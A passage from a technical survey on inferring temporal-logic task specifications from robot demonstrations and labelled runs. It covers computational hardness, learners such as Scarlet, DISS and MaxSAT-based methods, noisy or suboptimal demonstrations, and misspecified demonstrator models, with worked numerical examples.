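Inference is NP-complete for every other language in the family, even if only two or three different observations can occur at each instant. The easy languages cannot express most robot tasks. Even "reach a charger and reach a drying tile" requires combining "eventually" with "and".

Accepting a formula larger than the smallest one reduces the computation needed, but only to some extent. For the language with just "next" and "and", Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that finds a formula at most three times the smallest size. They also prove that there is some percentage for which no polynomial-time method can always find a formula within that percentage of the smallest size, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time.

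Hardness for a fragment doesn't always carry over to the full language, because additional operators may allow a shorter formula that is easier to find. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2023) proves hardness for full LTL and for CTL, the branching-time logic that can express "it is always possible to return". It turns any instance of the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a Boolean formula true, into an LTL learning problem, and then turns LTL learning into CTL learning. The follow-up by the same authors, *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (2024), connects the hardness to operators that join two formulas. This makes sense because chains of one-place operators simplify ("eventually eventually a" means "eventually a"), and only a modest number of different chains remain on traces of length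 n.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems concern the worst case as the examples and the permitted formula size grow without limit. If an engineer fixes the vocabulary and caps the size, the number of candidate formulas is constant, and trying them all takes time proportional to the amount of data. Whether this is practical depends on how large that number is. The language counted above has 350,560 formulas with at most six nodes. Testing each on 2,000 traces requires about 700 million checks, which take 70 seconds at an assumed speed of ten million checks per second. With a cap of nine nodes, the search takes about 33 hours at the same speed.

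Enumeration can do much better than this by reusing the results for small formulas when evaluating larger ones. The method in Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) handles up to 5.1 million candidates this way and takes 8.8 seconds for target formulas of size 7.

Raha and colleagues instead restrict the language. Their program, Scarlet, enumerates *directed formulas*, which describe events in a fixed order. For example, F(office ∧ F X container) means that the robot visits the office and later the trash container. Swapping the successes and failures gives a matching set of "always" formulas. Scarlet then joins promising formulas with "and" and "or". It scores formulas higher for classifying more traces correctly and lower for being larger, then tries joining each of the five best with the others. In one example, the container formula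 accepts two failed runs in which the robot crossed a wet area. The formula G ¬wet rejects both, so joining the two formulas with "and" separates all the successful runs from the failed ones.

Scarlet cannot learn formulas that use "until" or any nesting of "eventually" and "always", and it may not find the smallest formula. But it is an *anytime* algorithm, which means it keeps the best formula found so far and can return it when time runs out. Raha and colleagues compared it with two programs that look for minimal formulas. They generated 256 sets of 50 to 2,000 labelled traces from eight common formulas and allowed 15 minutes for each set. Scarlet ran out of time on 13 sets, and the others on 36 and 85. On the 170 sets that all three finished, Scarlet's formula was longer than the others' in 20 cases, usually only slightly.

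In two further experiments, Scarlet's running time grew almost linearly with the number of traces but almost exponentially with the size of the formula. With traces of length 10, it could learn "visit three regions in any order", a formula with eight nodes, from as many as 50,000 traces. For "visit three regions in this order", it began to fail at 6,000. The largest target, "visit five regions in any order", has 14 nodes. From 200 traces, Scarlet found it in 0.7 seconds on average, then spent the rest of its allotted 15 minutes looking for a shorter formula.

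The targets suited Scarlet because Raha and colleagues left out formulas with "until". Scarlet cannot learn the drying rule in general. The rule forbids a trip from water to a charger with no drying tile in between, and expressing this for trips of any length requires "until" or "since". Given labelled runs of the charging robot, Scarlet could still return a formula that separated them, but that formula would be wrong on some longer run.

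Newer programs raise the practical limits but don't remove the exponential growth. *LTL Learning on GPUs* (Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger, 2024) evaluates many formulas in parallel on a graphics processor. It reports handling at least 2,048 times as many traces as earlier learners and running at least 46 times faster on average. For large inputs, it splits the examples into groups and joins the formulas learned from each, so the result may be longer than necessary. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) enumerates small temporal formulas and chooses which ones to join by solving a generalised set cover problem, much as Scarlet does. It reports running more than 100 times faster than earlier programs on 70% of its benchmarks. These speedups were measured on labelled traces, and they don't show how large a formula can be learned from demonstrations.

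Unlike labelled traces, demonstrations contain no labelled failures. A learner therefore can't simply look for a formula that separates two groups, and the theorems about labelled traces don't apply directly. Instead, the learner has to compare each candidate formula with what the environment makes likely, so the cost of inference also depends on the state space.

### Scoring a candidate against the environment

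Calculating the 2017 score requires the chance rate, the probability that random actions satisfy the formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that computing this rate is #P-complete in general. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, rather than deciding whether one exists.

Suppose a robot passes 30 switches and sets each one on or off at random, and the specification can be any Boolean formula about the final settings. The chance rate is then the number of settings that satisfy the formula, divided by 2^30. An exact method for computing chance rates would therefore count the solutions of arbitrary Boolean formulas, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists.

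The computation is easy when the world and the automaton are small. An 8 by 8 grid and the five-state automaton for the charging robot's whole task give 320 combinations of grid cell and automaton state. If the robot has four actions and sometimes slips, so that each action has two possible outcomes, there are 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, possible histories of ten steps. The learner can avoid listing them by keeping a table of the probability that a random run is in each combination, and updating the table at each step. With four actions and ten steps, this takes 12,800 updates, each of which covers both outcomes.

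An agent with a reward machine uses these same pairs of environment state and automaton state to choose its actions. Together the pairs form the *product* of the environment and the automaton, and both exact scoring and exact planning can run on it.

The product's size is the number of world states multiplied by the number of combinations of automaton states. A world described by 20 yes-or-no features has 2^20 = 1,048,576 states. Suppose the task joins three formulas, each with an eight-state automaton. The automata have up to 8 · 8 · 8 = 512 combinations of states, so the product can have about 537 million states. Storing one eight-byte number per state takes 4.3 gigabytes. With four actions and two outcomes each, updating the whole table once takes about 4.3 billion steps. At an assumed speed of 100 million steps per second, that is 43 seconds, so computing a chance rate for ten-step runs,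 which requires ten updates, takes about seven minutes. The 2017 search computed its 172 chance rates in an average of 0.4 seconds each. In the larger world, computing 172 chance rates would take more than 20 hours, and every additional yes-or-no feature would double the time.

The 512 is an upper limit, because overlapping formulas rule out many combinations, as they did for the table-setting robot. Features of the world, such as which doors are open and where objects lie, often vary independently, so the number of their combinations is harder to reduce. An engineer could drop features that affect neither the formula nor the relevant movements, but the learner doesn't know the formula yet, so it would have to simplify the world again for each candidate.

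Kasenberg and Scheutz found that computing with the product was slow even in a world far smaller than this one. Their bound for one round of computation is proportional to |S|² · |Q| · |U|, where S, Q and U are the sets of environment states, automaton states and actions. The square allows for worlds where any state can follow any other. With the version of the score that considers the demonstrator's actions, their search took about 6 minutes in a world with two states and about 9 hours and 9 minutes in the vacuum-cleaning robot's world, which has 77. Each search ran for 50 generations of 100 formulas, so the longer one took an average of 6.6 seconds per formula if all of them needed scoring. Kasenberg and Scheutz conclude that the method is certainly intractable for much larger worlds.

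A program can estimate a formula's chance rate q by simulation, running random actions many times and counting how often the formula holds. The number of runs it needs depends on q, not on the number of states. For a typical error of 10%, it needs about 100 · (1 − q)/q runs, which is 900 for q = 0.1 but about 100 million for q = 0.000001. An error of 10% is often acceptable, since it changes the score of a formula that five out of five demonstrations satisfy by only about 0.5. But simulation is least reliable for strict formulas, which tend to have the highest scores and the lowest chance rates. If none of 10,000 random runs satisfies either of two such formulas, the simulation doesn't show which is stricter. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used simulation only for a first estimate and then computed the exact value.

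A learner can also leave the environment out of the score by assuming a chance rate for each formula, as the Bayesian learner of Shah and colleagues does. Computing exact chance rates for its 200 million candidates would take two and a half years at 0.4 seconds each. With assumed rates, scoring takes almost no computation, but the learner becomes overconfident.

### Decision diagrams

The exact values in 2017 came from *binary decision diagrams*, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia made them the centre of their 2019 method. The method starts from the tree of everything that can happen, in which the agent's choices alternate with chance events. Two rules then shrink the tree:

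1. If a choice makes no difference to whether the run satisfies the formula, delete it.
2. If two parts of the tree are identical from some point on, keep one copy and point to it from both places.

For example, once the robot touches lava, it has failed whatever it does next, so everything that follows shrinks to a single "failed" node. The program encodes the dynamics and the formula as small diagrams and combines them, without ever building the full tree.

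Scoring takes more computation in this model than in the 2017 one. For each candidate, the program must work out how a demonstrator with that goal would act, as well as how often random actions succeed. The rationality coefficient controls how strongly the modelled demonstrator favours success. The program adjusts this coefficient by bisection until the modelled success rate matches the observed one. Each attempt takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, so compressing the diagram saves time on every attempt.

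The table gives the sizes for some of the specifications that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested on an 8 by 8 grid with runs of ten steps.

| Specification | Nodes in the diagram | Time to build it |
|---|---|---|
| "true" | 1 | 0.48 s |
| avoid lava | 1,797 | 1.5 s |
| reach a charger | 1,628 | 1.2 s |
| don't charge while wet | 850 | 1.6 s |
| avoid lava and don't charge while wet | 1,913 | 1.5 s |
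| all three requirements | 577 | 1.6 s |

An explicit table of steps, cells, actions and automaton states would have 12,800 entries for the whole task, so the diagram is about 22 times smaller. The whole task also needs fewer nodes than any of its three parts, so a longer formula does not always take more computation to score. This is plausibly because a strict task leaves fewer ways to succeed, so more of the tree collapses into failure.

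Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia prove that the size of the diagram is at most

τ · (log₂|A| + q) · 2^q · |A| · |S| · |Q|,

where τ is the number of steps, A the set of actions, S and Q the sets of environment and automaton states, and q here the number of coin flips needed to imitate one chance event. Run length enters as a factor and no longer as an exponent. This is the advance over listing every history. For the whole task, with five coin flips to imitate a slip of 1/32, the bound is about 2.9 million nodes, some 5,000 times the actual 577. It is very cautious for a simple grid.

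The bound still depends on the number of states, so for a world with 20 features it is over 16,000 times the bound for the grid. The actual size of the diagram depends on how regular the world is and on the order of the diagram's variables. The experiment does not test whether the diagram stays small. The method also requires known dynamics and a maximum run length, and it scores only the candidates it is given. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call the choice of candidates a major open question.

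### Scoring fewer candidates

*Demonstration-informed specification search* (DISS), the 2021 method that learned the drying rule and the lava rule from two demonstrations, addresses that question. It uses what is surprising about the demonstrations to decide which candidate to try next:

1. A solver proposes a small automaton that agrees with all the labelled runs collected so far. At the start there are none.
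2. A planner computes how someone with that goal would behave. At each point where the demonstrator could have acted differently, the program works out whether the demonstrations would become more or less probable if the alternatives were more valuable.
3. The program samples a run that departs from the demonstrations at one of these points, preferring points with a large effect, and reverses the candidate's verdict on it. A run that the candidate accepts becomes an example of failure, or the reverse.
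4. The solver proposes a new automaton that agrees with the longer list. The program usually keeps it if the sum of its size and the surprise of the demonstrations is lower, and occasionally keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

Suppose the current candidate is "charge and avoid lava", which doesn't explain the wet robot's detour to a brown tile. The detour would make more sense if the direct route counted as a failure, so the program labels it as one, and the solver has to find an automaton that rejects that route, such as one with the drying rule.

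Given the first requirement and one incomplete demonstration, DISS found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. Given two complete demonstrations and no prior knowledge, it improved greatly after about 15 iterations, when it discovered that lava is a permanent failure. The intended automaton has only six transitions that change its state. The full runs of the two experiments took 353 and 542 seconds. Trying automata in order of size took 820 and 617 seconds and found less probable ones. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prefer to compare iterations, because DISS often returns to an automaton it has already scored, which makes its running time look better than it should.

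In both DISS experiments, most of the time went into planning for each new automaton, on an 8 by 8 grid with a horizon of 15 steps. DISS reduces the number of candidates to score but not the time needed to score each one, so it would slow down in a larger world, as other methods would. In every iteration, the solver must also find a small automaton consistent with the labelled runs, which is an NP-hard problem. This is feasible in the experiments because the automata are tiny and there are few labelled runs. DISS is not guaranteed to find the most probable automaton.

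### Planning when the dynamics are unknown

The methods so far assume that the learner knows how the world responds to its actions. A robot that has inferred a formula may still have to learn this by trial and error. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2022) proves a limit on such robots that no amount of computing power removes.

They ask for a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee, which means that after a number of trials fixed in advance from the size of the world and the desired accuracy and confidence, the robot's policy is almost certainly close to the best one. They show that an LTL objective allows such a guarantee only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Reach a charger within ten steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach a charger" and "always avoid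 lava" do not when runs are endless.

For example, suppose a robot must patrol one of two corridors forever without touching lava. One corridor is safe, while in the other the robot slips into lava with probability p at each step, and it doesn't know which is which. On an endless run, an accident in the second corridor is certain even if p is tiny. If the robot practises for 10,000 steps in each corridor and p is one in a million, it has a 99% chance of seeing no accident, in which case it has to guess. A billion practice steps would not help if p were one in a hundred billion. No number of practice steps fixed in advance is enough for every possible p.

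If the patrol lasts only 100 steps and p is one in a million, the wrong corridor causes an accident with a probability of about 0.0001, so a wrong guess hardly matters. The theorem is therefore no obstacle when a learner infers formulas and a robot pursues them over runs of fixed length, as in most of the experiments described here. It matters when a formula is learned from short demonstrations and a robot must satisfy it indefinitely.

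Guarantees become possible again if one adds an assumption about the world or changes the objective. Suppose the engineer knows that any possible accident has at least a 1% chance of happening at each step. Then 300 steps without an accident rule out the dangerous corridor with about 95% confidence. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, introduce a measure of how quickly a policy settles into satisfying its objective. Their guarantee requires a number of trials polynomial in this measure and the other relevant parameters. Another option is to let the requirement expire at random, as in the geometric version of LTL that Littman, Topcu and colleagues proposed in 2017. "Always avoid lava" then means "avoid lava until the rule expires", and a small risk causes only a small loss. Someone has to supply the minimum probability,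 the settling time or the expiry rate, and short demonstrations provide little information about any of them.

### Are useful intentions small enough?

People who work on these learners can argue that the limits rarely matter in practice because useful rules are short. Raha and colleagues took their test formulas from a survey of engineers' specifications by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues, in which patterns such as "p never happens" and "p eventually happens" recur. Roy and Huang's 36 targets also follow such patterns and have at most seven nodes. The drying rule has between six and ten, depending on how one writes and counts it.

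This evidence suffers from selection bias. Researchers chose targets that their programs had a chance of finding, and the survey covers software requirements that engineers had already broken down into separate rules. Setting a dinner table is an ordinary task, yet its true formula in Shah and colleagues' experiment has about 60 nodes when written out with its conditions. The language whose formulas were counted at the start of this section has more than 10^60 formulas of that size. The learner succeeded because an engineer had supplied a template that ruled out nearly all of them.

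The dinner table example also suggests that a formula's total size is a poor measure of how hard it is to learn. All of its parts are short, and a program can build long formulas by finding short parts and joining them, as Scarlet does with its five regions. This works best when each part looks plausible by itself. In the 2019 experiment, a learner that discarded weak parts early would have lost "avoid lava", but keeping weak parts means scoring far more combinations.

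Measuring tasks that nobody selected for their formulas could settle the disagreement. Researchers would need to collect everyday tasks, have the people who set them judge many runs, including some in altered surroundings, and find the shortest formula that reproduces those judgements. The useful measurements would be the size of each formula, the size of its largest part that cannot be split, the number of propositions, and the size of the product of its automaton with a realistic environment. The last is needed because exact scoring can take a lot of computation even when the formula is short. For example, "eventually reach a charger" has two nodes and a two-state automaton, but in a world with 20 yes-or-no features the product has more than two million states.

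## How errors in the demonstrations change the inferred formula

Even a fast learner can return the wrong formula if its examples are faulty. Four kinds of fault matter, and they need different remedies.

| Fault | Example with the charging robot | Do more runs help? |
|---|---|---|
| slip | the person means to avoid lava but steers onto it once | yes, if slips are rare and random |
| wrong label | someone marks a run through lava as a success | yes, if wrong labels are rare and random |
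| wrongly recorded trace | the colour sensor misses a red tile | yes, unless it always misses the same tile |
| systematic suboptimality or bias | the person always makes a needlessly wide detour around lava | no |

A learner may be unable to distinguish a slip from a wrong label. A demonstration counts as a success unless someone labels it a failure, so a run in which the person slipped onto lava is a failure mislabeled as a success. A learner with a model of the dynamics can attribute some slips to the wind, but not those caused by inattention.

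### What one bad trace does

Suppose each robot run has three steps and "red" is the only proposition. The learner receives a successful run that never touches red and three failures, which touch red only at step 1, only at step 2 and only at step 3. The formula G ¬red separates the success from the failures. Someone then adds a run that touches red at steps 1 and 3 and mistakenly labels it a success. A learner that must fit all five runs can no longer return G ¬red. It could instead return a formula that reflects the mistake rather than the task, requiring the robot to stay off red at step 2 and to be on red at step 1 if and only if it is on red at step 3.

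When some labels are wrong, a formula that fits every label usually still exists, but it may be very long. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *MaxSAT-based temporal logic inference from noisy data*, build one by taking every pair of a success and a failure, describing the success at the first step where the two differ, and joining these descriptions with "and" and "or". The formula's size grows with the square of the number of traces times the length of the longest trace. For 100 traces of 15 steps, that is about 150,000 nodes. Exact learners look for a much smaller formula, but every wrong label pushes them towards a long one of this kind. If an error leaves the same trace labelled both a success and a failure, no formula fits.

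When all the demonstrations are supposed to be successes, a bad trace has the opposite effect. A learner that keeps only the rules every demonstration satisfies will drop G ¬red after a single run through lava, no matter how many other runs avoided it.

### Allowing a share of errors

Gaglione and colleagues instead look for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a chosen share κ of the traces. In the three-step example, a limit of one run in five brings back G ¬red. Their method uses a solver for MaxSAT, a variant of the satisfiability problem in which some constraints are compulsory and others are optional and carry weights:

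1. Fix the number of nodes n, starting at 1. Yes-or-no variables record which symbol each node carries and which nodes are its children.
2. For every trace, node and step, a further variable records whether the part of the formula at that node holds there. Compulsory constraints give the operators their meaning. For example, if node 3 is "next" and its child is node 2, the value of node 3 at each step must equal the value of node 2 one step later.
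3. For each of the m traces, add an optional constraint of weight 1/m, which requires the value of the whole formula to match the label.
4. The solver meets all the compulsory constraints and as much of the optional weight as possible. If that weight is at least 1 − κ, read off the formula. Otherwise, add a node and repeat.

The tests used 148 sets of 12 to 1,000 labelled traces, generated from common formula patterns, and a noisy copy of each set with up to 5% of its labels reversed. Each learner had 15 minutes per set, and the average times evidently count an unfinished set as 15 minutes.

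| Learner | Unfinished, clean | Average time, clean | Average size, clean | Unfinished, noisy | Average time, noisy | Average size, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact fit | 36 | 293 s | 3.8 | 124 | 781 s | 6.0 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1% | 47 | 357 s | 3.5 | 130 | 801 s | 4.9 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 5% | 27 | 218 s | 2.9 | 87 | 549 s | 3.0 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 10% | 26 | 212 s | 2.6 | 40 | 276 s | 2.5 |
| decision tree, κ = 5% | 7 | 75 s | 30.9 | 38 | 282 s | 56.6 |

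Noise stopped the exact learner from finishing on most sets, while the learner with a 10% error limit still finished 108 of the 148 sets. When almost no error is allowed, the MaxSAT learner does slightly worse than the exact learner because MaxSAT is a harder problem to solve. The decision tree learner uses a small formula to split the traces into two groups, then splits each group again in the same way. The version in the table is fast because it accepts rather crude splits, but its combined formula is too long to read easily.

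These results measure speed and formula size, not whether the learner found the formula that generated the traces. The method doesn't guarantee that either. If the true formula misclassifies at most a share κ of the noisy traces, the method returns a formula no larger than the true one, but it may be a different one. The returned formulas average 2.5 nodes, while some of the patterns have eight or more, which suggests that the method often returns a different formula.

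The method is most likely to miss rules that people rarely break. Suppose 100 correctly labelled runs include 50 successes, 42 failures that never reached a charger and 8 failures that reached one by way of lava. The formula F yellow misclassifies only the last 8, which the method cannot distinguish from labelling errors. With κ = 10%, the search therefore stops at two nodes or fewer, before it reaches a formula that includes the lava rule.

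More accuracy can also take much more computation. Gaglione and colleagues tried to describe the strategies of a simulated ball-pushing robot in signal temporal logic, using 300 traces per strategy. For one strategy, they found a two-node formula with a 19.3% error rate in 37 seconds, but a three-node formula with a 15.7% error rate took 38 minutes.

*It's Not a Feature, It's a Bug* applies a similar solver to automata, but discards individual observations, as few as possible, instead of whole traces. This suits faults such as a lost message, which leave the rest of a trace intact.

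The MaxSAT method also depends on labelled failures. Given only demonstrations, it could return "true", so a learner without labelled failures still needs something like the 2017 score.

### When tolerating slips discards a good run

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues present that score's handling of noisy examples as an advantage over earlier ways of learning formulas from examples. But tolerating slips can also lead the learner to treat a good demonstration as a slip.

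Suppose a person gives five successful demonstrations. The intended formula has a chance rate of 0.1, and all five demonstrations satisfy it. A stricter formula adds "stay out of the water" and has a chance rate of 0.01. Four demonstrations satisfy it, but in the fifth the person deliberately waded through water and then dried the robot. The intended formula scores 2.303 per demonstration and the stricter one scores 3.186.

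The difference is 0.883 per demonstration, or 4.42 for all five, and e^4.42 is about 83. If both formulas were equally plausible beforehand, the learner assigns the wrong one about 83 times the probability of the other.

More data of the same kind make this worse. With 20 demonstrations, 16 of which stay dry, the odds are 83 to the fourth power, or about 47 million to 1. This can also happen when the added rule is less than ten times as strict. With five demonstrations, the stricter formula is favored when its chance rate is below about 0.03. If only one run in 20 breaks it, a chance rate below about 0.072 is enough.

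The cause is that the score estimates the demonstrator's success rate separately for each formula. Under the stricter formula, it assumes a person who fails one time in five, and nothing counts against that assumption. If the learner instead assumed the same failure rate under both formulas, the result would depend on that rate:

| Assumed failure rate | Score of the intended formula | Score of the stricter formula | Odds |
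|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11.46 | 13.79 | 10 to 1 for the stricter |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.51 | 11.52 | about even |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.51 | 9.22 | 10 to 1 for the intended |

The learner therefore needs to know how reliable the person is, but it cannot tell from the runs alone, because whether a run was a failure depends on the formula. If the person could mark the wet run as a deliberate success, that would resolve the question immediately.

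### Errors inside the trace

A wrong label affects one bit of information about a run, but a faulty sensor can change any entry in its trace. If the measurements are continuous, a learner can surround each one with an interval of possible values, as *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Baharisangari, 2021) does. For true-or-false propositions, where an entry is the value of one proposition at one step, *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of entries that differ between two traces of the same length.

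The user supplies a bound k on the number of wrong entries per trace. The learner replaces each observed trace with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most k entries. With two propositions, two steps and k = 1, the group contains the observed trace and four alternatives. A formula fits a successful run if it accepts at least one trace in the group, and fits a failed run if it rejects at least one.

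The search extends the MaxSAT method with a yes-or-no variable for each possible trace, which records whether the learner selects it. Compulsory constraints ensure that the formula accepts every selected version of a success and rejects every selected version of a failure. Each group of possible traces from which the learner selects nothing adds a penalty of 1 divided by the number of observed traces. The solver minimises the total penalty, and the learner returns the smallest formula whose penalty is within κ. Minimising a numerical expression over yes-or-no variables in this way is called *pseudo-Boolean optimisation*. The user can also require certain propositions to appear in the formula.

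Fahim and colleagues first test the method on an air-conditioning system with the rule

G((hot ∧ occupied) ⇒ X AC),

which means that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. They corrupted up to one entry per trace and set κ to 25%. The table compares their method with the learner of Gaglione and colleagues, both in its original form and in a version that had to use "AC" and "occupied" ("occ" in the table).

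| Corrupted entries | MaxSAT | MaxSAT with required propositions | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC, steps 3–4 | ¬hot U X hot (4.4 s) | G(AC ⇒ F occ) (2.3 s) | G(AC ⇒ occ) (16.7 s) |
| hot, steps 1–4 | F AC ∧ ¬AC (8.2 s) | G(AC ⇒ occ) (0.86 s) | G(AC ⇒ occ) (27.2 s) |
| occ, steps 2–3 | X hot (0.09 s) | AC ⇒ G occ (0.8 s) | G(AC ⇒ occ) (6.5 s) |
| occ, steps 3–4 | F AC ∧ ¬AC (4.4 s) | (F AC) U occ (0.84 s) | ((F occ U AC) ⇒ AC) ⇒ G AC (73.1 s) |

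In three of the four cases, the new method learned that the room is occupied whenever the air conditioning is on. This reverses the rule and omits the temperature and the delay, so a system that never switches on satisfies the learned formula. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge the reversal but regard the formula as closer to the intended behaviour than the alternatives. The preference for small formulas may partly explain the error, since G(AC ⇒ occ) has four distinct parts and the true rule has seven. But it doesn't explain the last row, where the learned formula also has seven parts.

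The second experiment uses six common patterns and limits κ of 14% to 25%.

| True formula | Corrupted entries | MaxSAT | MaxSAT with required propositions | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(b ⇒ G a) | b, step 1 | ¬b (0.16 s) | b ⇒ G a (1.3 s) | G(b ⇒ a) (4.3 s) |
| F b ⇒ (¬a U b) | b, step 3 | b (0.09 s) | (a ⇒ b) U b (6 s) | ¬a U b (23.5 s) |
| G ¬a | a, step 4 | G a (1.8 s) | ¬a (2 s) | ¬a (7.1 s) |
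| G ¬a ∨ F(a ∧ F b) | b, step 2 | X a (0.13 s) | b ⇒ X a (1.7 s) | (b ⇒ a) U a (5.2 s) |
| F a | a, step 3 | a (0.05 s) | a (0.05 s) | a (0.05 s) |
| F b ⇒ (a U b) | b, steps 3–6 | b (0.03 s) | a U b (1.04 s) | a U b (30.5 s) |

The last row allows up to four wrong entries per trace, and the others allow one. No method recovered the true formula in any of the ten rows of the two tables. Fahim and colleagues count five of these six patterns as partly recovered, and in the first row their formula keeps a condition on every step, which the rival method's formula lacks. But the last two columns contain the same formula in the third, fifth and sixth rows, and equivalent formulas in the second, because (a ⇒ b) U b and ¬a U b both mean that b happens and a does not happen before it. Much of the improvement over the original learner therefore seems to come from specifying which propositions matter.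 Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan to replace the comparison by eye with a formal measure of distance between formulas.

The new method was also slower in every row but one, and up to 87 times slower than the version with required propositions. The number of possible traces makes this hard to avoid. A trace with 20 steps and 5 propositions has 100 entries. If up to two are wrong, the number of possible traces is

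1 + 100 + (100 · 99)/2 = 5,051.

For a formula with seven nodes, the solver needs 7 · 20 = 140 truth values per possible trace, or about 707,000 across all the possible traces for one observed trace. Allowing a third error raises the number of possible traces to 166,751. The experiments kept the problem small by confining the errors to one proposition and at most four steps.

A generous error bound also weakens the evidence from failed runs. For example, with the rule G ¬red and k = 1, a failed run that never touched red differs by one entry from a run that did. The learner can therefore explain the failure by a red tile missing from the record, so no failure can count against the rule, whatever its actual cause.

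### Demonstrators who take the long way

People can also complete a task correctly but inefficiently. In *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson assume that the demonstrator satisfies the formula while trying to keep some quantity low, such as path length. The learner can then infer the formula from successful demonstrations alone, which matters in robotics because demonstrating failures could mean dropping fragile objects or crashing.

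Their learner receives neither the formula nor the exact regions in which its propositions hold. To locate a region, it uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold when no small change can lower the cost without breaking a constraint. Suppose a robot moves from (0, 0) to (4, 0) by way of one intermediate point (2, y), must keep y at or above an unknown boundary θ, and minimises the sum of its squared step lengths. The cost is

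2 · (2² + y²) = 8 + 2y²,

with derivative 4y. The KKT conditions require a number λ ≥ 0 such that

4y = λ and λ · (y − θ) = 0.

If the person demonstrates y = 1, then λ = 4. Since λ is not zero, θ must be 1. In other words, the robot would have saved effort by going lower, so something must have stopped it at exactly that height.

If the demonstrations don't satisfy these conditions exactly, the learner can minimise the total violation instead. This helps with small, inconsistent errors. But if the true boundary is 0.9 and the person always leaves a margin of 0.1, a boundary at 1 fits every run exactly. The learned region is wrong by the size of the margin, and more runs of the same kind will not correct it.

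To learn the formula's logical structure, Chou and colleagues assume that each demonstration costs at most (1 + δ) times the lowest possible cost. The learner proposes a formula and searches for a run that satisfies it at a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. If such a run exists, the demonstration would be too inefficient under that formula, so the learner rejects the formula and adds the lower-cost run to its examples of failure.

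Suppose a person who has to visit A and then B covers 12 metres when 10 would have been enough. The shortest route that visits at least one of the two places is 6 metres, and the shortest that visits both in any order is 9 metres.

| δ | Cost limit | A or B (6 m) | A and B in any order (9 m) | A, then B (10 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9 m | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| 0.25 | 9.6 m | rejected | rejected | kept |
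| 0.5 | 8 m | rejected | kept | kept |

If δ is too small, the learner rejects the true formula and tries others. If it is too large, the learner also accepts weaker formulas and returns "both in any order" because that formula is shorter. Chou and colleagues suggest estimating δ from repeated demonstrations, which can reveal inconsistency but not, by themselves, an inefficiency that the person repeats every time.

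A condition called *spec-optimality* rules out many candidate formulas before this search. Roughly, the demonstrator must enter or avoid a region at extra cost only when the formula requires it. Every run with the lowest possible cost meets this condition, but an inefficient run may not, so imposing it on a careless demonstrator could exclude the true formula.

Chou and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. If the structure of the formula is known, the method can also identify points that lie inside a region, or outside it, for every set of boundaries consistent with the demonstrations. A plan that relies only on these points satisfies the formula whichever of those boundaries are correct. These guarantees require every demonstration to succeed, so the method can handle inefficient demonstrations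 but not ones that fail at the task. For complicated robot dynamics, the quick search for a lower-cost run can miss one that exists. If the cost function is also unknown, the whole search may never finish.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

Every learner relies on some model of how intentions lead to behaviour, and real people, such as the person who always leaves a margin, may not fit it. Skalse and Abate study this mismatch for numerical rewards in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, so any error comes from the model rather than from too little data.

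Some mistakes are harmless in their analysis. In the model where the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β · value), doubling β and halving all the rewards leaves the predictions unchanged. A learner with the wrong β therefore finds the right reward up to a scale factor, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. A wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the dynamics can cause serious errors. Suppose a strong charger 12 moves away is worth twice as much to someone as a weak one 2 moves away. With a discount factor of 0.9, they would still choose the weak charger, because 0.9² = 0.81 exceeds 2 · 0.9¹² = 0.56. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99 would conclude from this choice that the strong charger is worth at most 11% more than the weak one. The 2024 paper concludes that even very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

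These theorems concern rewards and do not apply directly to formulas. The result about β does not carry over, because a formula's values are fixed at 0 and 1 and no scale factor can absorb the error. Suppose the intended formula has a chance rate of 0.1, the demonstrator succeeds 80% of the time, and the learner assumes a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The average score per demonstration is

0.8 · ln(0.99999/0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.00001/0.9) = −0.44.

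The formula "true" scores 0, so the learner selects it over the correct formula, and more demonstrations only increase the learner's confidence in that choice. The 2017 method avoids this by estimating the success rate from the data, but that estimate also produced the odds of 83 to 1.

Errors in the dynamics affect the inferred formula because they change the chance rates. If all five demonstrations satisfy a rule and the learner estimates the rule's chance rate as 0.01 when it is 0.05, the rule gets 5⁵ = 3,125 times too much weight. A wrong discount factor matters less, since the 2017 model evaluates runs of a fixed length without discounting.

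A demonstrator's habits can still be mistaken for part of the intended formula. For example, someone might always approach the charger from the east, while random runs that satisfy the intended formula do so half the time. Each demonstration then doubles the weight of the formula with "from the east" added, relative to the intended formula. After ten demonstrations, the odds in favour of the formula that includes the habit are about 1,000 to 1.

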